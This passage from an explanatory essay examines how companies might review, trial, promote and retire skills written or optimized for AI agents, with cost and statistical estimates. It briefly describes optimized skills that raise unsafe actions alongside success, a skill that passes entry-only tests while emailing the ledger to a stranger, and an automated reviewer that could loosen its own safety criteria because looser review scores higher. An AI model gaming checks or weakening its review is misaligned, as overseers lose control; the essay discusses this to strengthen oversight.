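The optimizer also led by 3.6 to 5.3 points when Tao and colleagues changed the model or the agent software. But people clearly led in cybersecurity (68.6 against 51.4 per cent), natural science (67.1 against 57.1) and finance (37.8 against 26.7). The optimizer's largest lead, 92 against 40 per cent, comes from just five mathematics tasks.

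The comparison favours the optimizer in one respect, because it fitted a separate skill to each task using automatic scores. SkillsBench's human authors had to write for a whole class of problems, independently of the benchmark. But the benchmark's human-written skills were unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on its rubric against 6.2 for public skills in general, so the optimizer would probably beat an ordinary human author by more.

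Where a program can score the results, people have therefore lost much of their advantage as authors. They are still needed as reviewers, to decide whether the company should allow a procedure that works. A `record_credit_note` skill that made every ledger entry correctly and also emailed the ledger to a stranger would pass a test that checked only the entries. Optimization can even make skills less safe. Zhang and colleagues' refined skills increased unsafe actions along with success. Tao and colleagues themselves recommend reviewing what optimized skills do, and when agents activate them, before deployment.

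### The review load

Suppose the invoice agent proposes a skill for each of its 20 unusual invoices a day, and an expenses agent proposes another 20. At 30 minutes each, reviewing the 40 proposals takes 20 hours a day, which is full-time work for two and a half employees. SkillsBench's maintainers spent at least 30 minutes on each submitted task that passed the automatic checks, and they accepted 87 of 400 submissions.

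Reviewers then have to check each new skill against those already approved. If the library has 200 skills, each proposal creates 200 new pairs, and 40 proposals a day create 8,000. Checking each pair for one minute would take another 133 hours a day. If about 4 per cent of pairs are risky, as estimated earlier for one public registry, each new skill would create about eight risky pairs.

Checking pairs only for skills that pass the individual review reduces the work. At SkillsBench's acceptance rate of 22 per cent, about nine skills would pass each day, and checking their 1,800 pairs with existing skills would take 30 hours. But the library would grow to about 1,100 skills after 100 working days, and checking nine more against them would take 165 hours. A computer can do most of this using the closure check described earlier, but someone still has to label what each new skill can do.

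Public registries are far beyond this scale. Li and colleagues counted 33,692 skills added on a single day in April 2026. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have taken more than 2,000 people a full working day.

Many proposals aren't worth reviewing. If a reviewer costs €60 an hour, the individual review costs €30, as much as three referrals. A skill for a problem that occurs once will never repay that, so the company could let the agent propose a skill only after the same problem has occurred several times. A smaller library is also easier for the agent to use. One study in Li's survey found that agents became much worse at choosing the right skill once a library had more than about 64 to 128 skills.

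### Trial use and promotion

A new skill can start with few permissions. Li describes staged admission, in which a system can hold a skill in quarantine, admit it provisionally, promote it or withdraw it. During its trial, `record_credit_note` could read invoices but write only to a draft ledger, which an employee approves. The reviewer then doesn't have to predict what the skill might do, because its permissions limit what it can do. A person still has to choose the limit and check the drafts, so the trial only postpones some of the work. The trial also can't test permissions that it withholds, so a new payment skill has to send real money at some point, perhaps with a limit of €100 at first.

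The system can then promote skills that do well. In *EvoMoSkill* (2026), new skills begin as candidates, become apprentices if they pass tests, and later become established. The system relies on the record of use instead of a person's judgement that the skill is reliable, but a record that supports a strong claim takes a long time to build. Twenty uses without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 uses without a failure, or about four years if the agent calls the skill twice a day.

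Existing systems set much lower standards. *SkillGraph* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes a skill if it has been used at least 20 times and has succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time. Another system in Li's survey reverses a change if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20 per cent. A fault that affects one task in 100 would have about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in those three. Such rules make sense in an open library, where skills serve as advice and the agent can ignore a bad one, but not for the only skill that can send a payment.

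A record can also credit the wrong skill. When a task succeeds, Skill1 raises the utility of every skill the search retrieved, including those the model didn't use. *SkillsVote* (2026) tries to identify which part of a run led to success before storing anything, and warns that wrongly credited experience can pollute the library. Even a correct record covers only harm that someone has noticed. If a supplier checks its account once a month, the company may promote a faulty credit-note skill before the first complaint arrives.

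### Automated review

Skill∞ has an automated reviewer that works in a separate session, where the author's reasoning can't influence it. The reviewer rejects revisions that make no real change, that agents never load, or that are unusable as written. It therefore replaces a person's judgement that a revision is a real improvement, but none of its grounds for rejection concerns harm.

The system can also rewrite its own review instructions. The reviewer has to confirm that a new version still includes a review, and the system cannot change the scoring. A company should also prevent the system from changing the safety criteria. Otherwise the optimizer may weaken them, because skills that pass a looser review score higher.

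Some automated reviews score new skills but don't block any. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), every proposed skill that compiles enters the library along with its review scores. The scores may help someone investigate later, but the agent can already use the skill.

Given the error rates of the scanners discussed earlier, the safest arrangement is to let software reject skills but not approve them. The company would lose some referrals if the software wrongly rejected a skill, but a wrong approval could cost it a payment. If software rejected 30 of the 40 daily proposals, people could review the other ten in five hours.

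### Retirement

Removing old skills reduces the number of pairs to check. The research agents in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) delete any skill that goes unused for five rounds in a row. When Skill1's library reaches 5,000 skills, it removes the one with the lowest value of

U(s) × log n(s)

where n(s) is the number of times the model has selected the skill. These rules replace a person's judgement that nobody needs the skill any more, and they can be badly wrong about rare emergencies. A skill that the agent has used once scores zero, because log 1 = 0, however well it worked. A skill for cancelling a fraudulent transfer might be unused for a year before it saves the company €10,000. In an open library, the agent could still try to cancel the transfer another way, but in a closed library it couldn't. People should therefore decide which skills the system may never delete.

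Systems also merge skills with similar descriptions, without a person judging whether the skills do the same job. "Pay the account on file" and "pay the account on the invoice" are similar descriptions, but the second skill would let a forged invoice redirect the money. A merged skill is a new skill, so it needs its own review.

*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retires a skill once the model has learned to perform the task without it. This keeps an open library small, but it moves the procedure from text that people can read into the model's weights. With a closed library, the agent would still need the skill to act.

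Skills in the library need retesting. *Skill-V* (2026) notes that systems seldom revisit a skill after storing it, and proposes treating each skill as a contract that new experience can disprove. *EvoMoSkill* reruns a fixed set of tasks and retires a skill if its success rate stays well below the rate at admission. These tests replace a person's judgement that an old approval still holds, but only for the situations in the fixed set. If the tasks contained only invoices in euros, they would miss the currency mistake described earlier.
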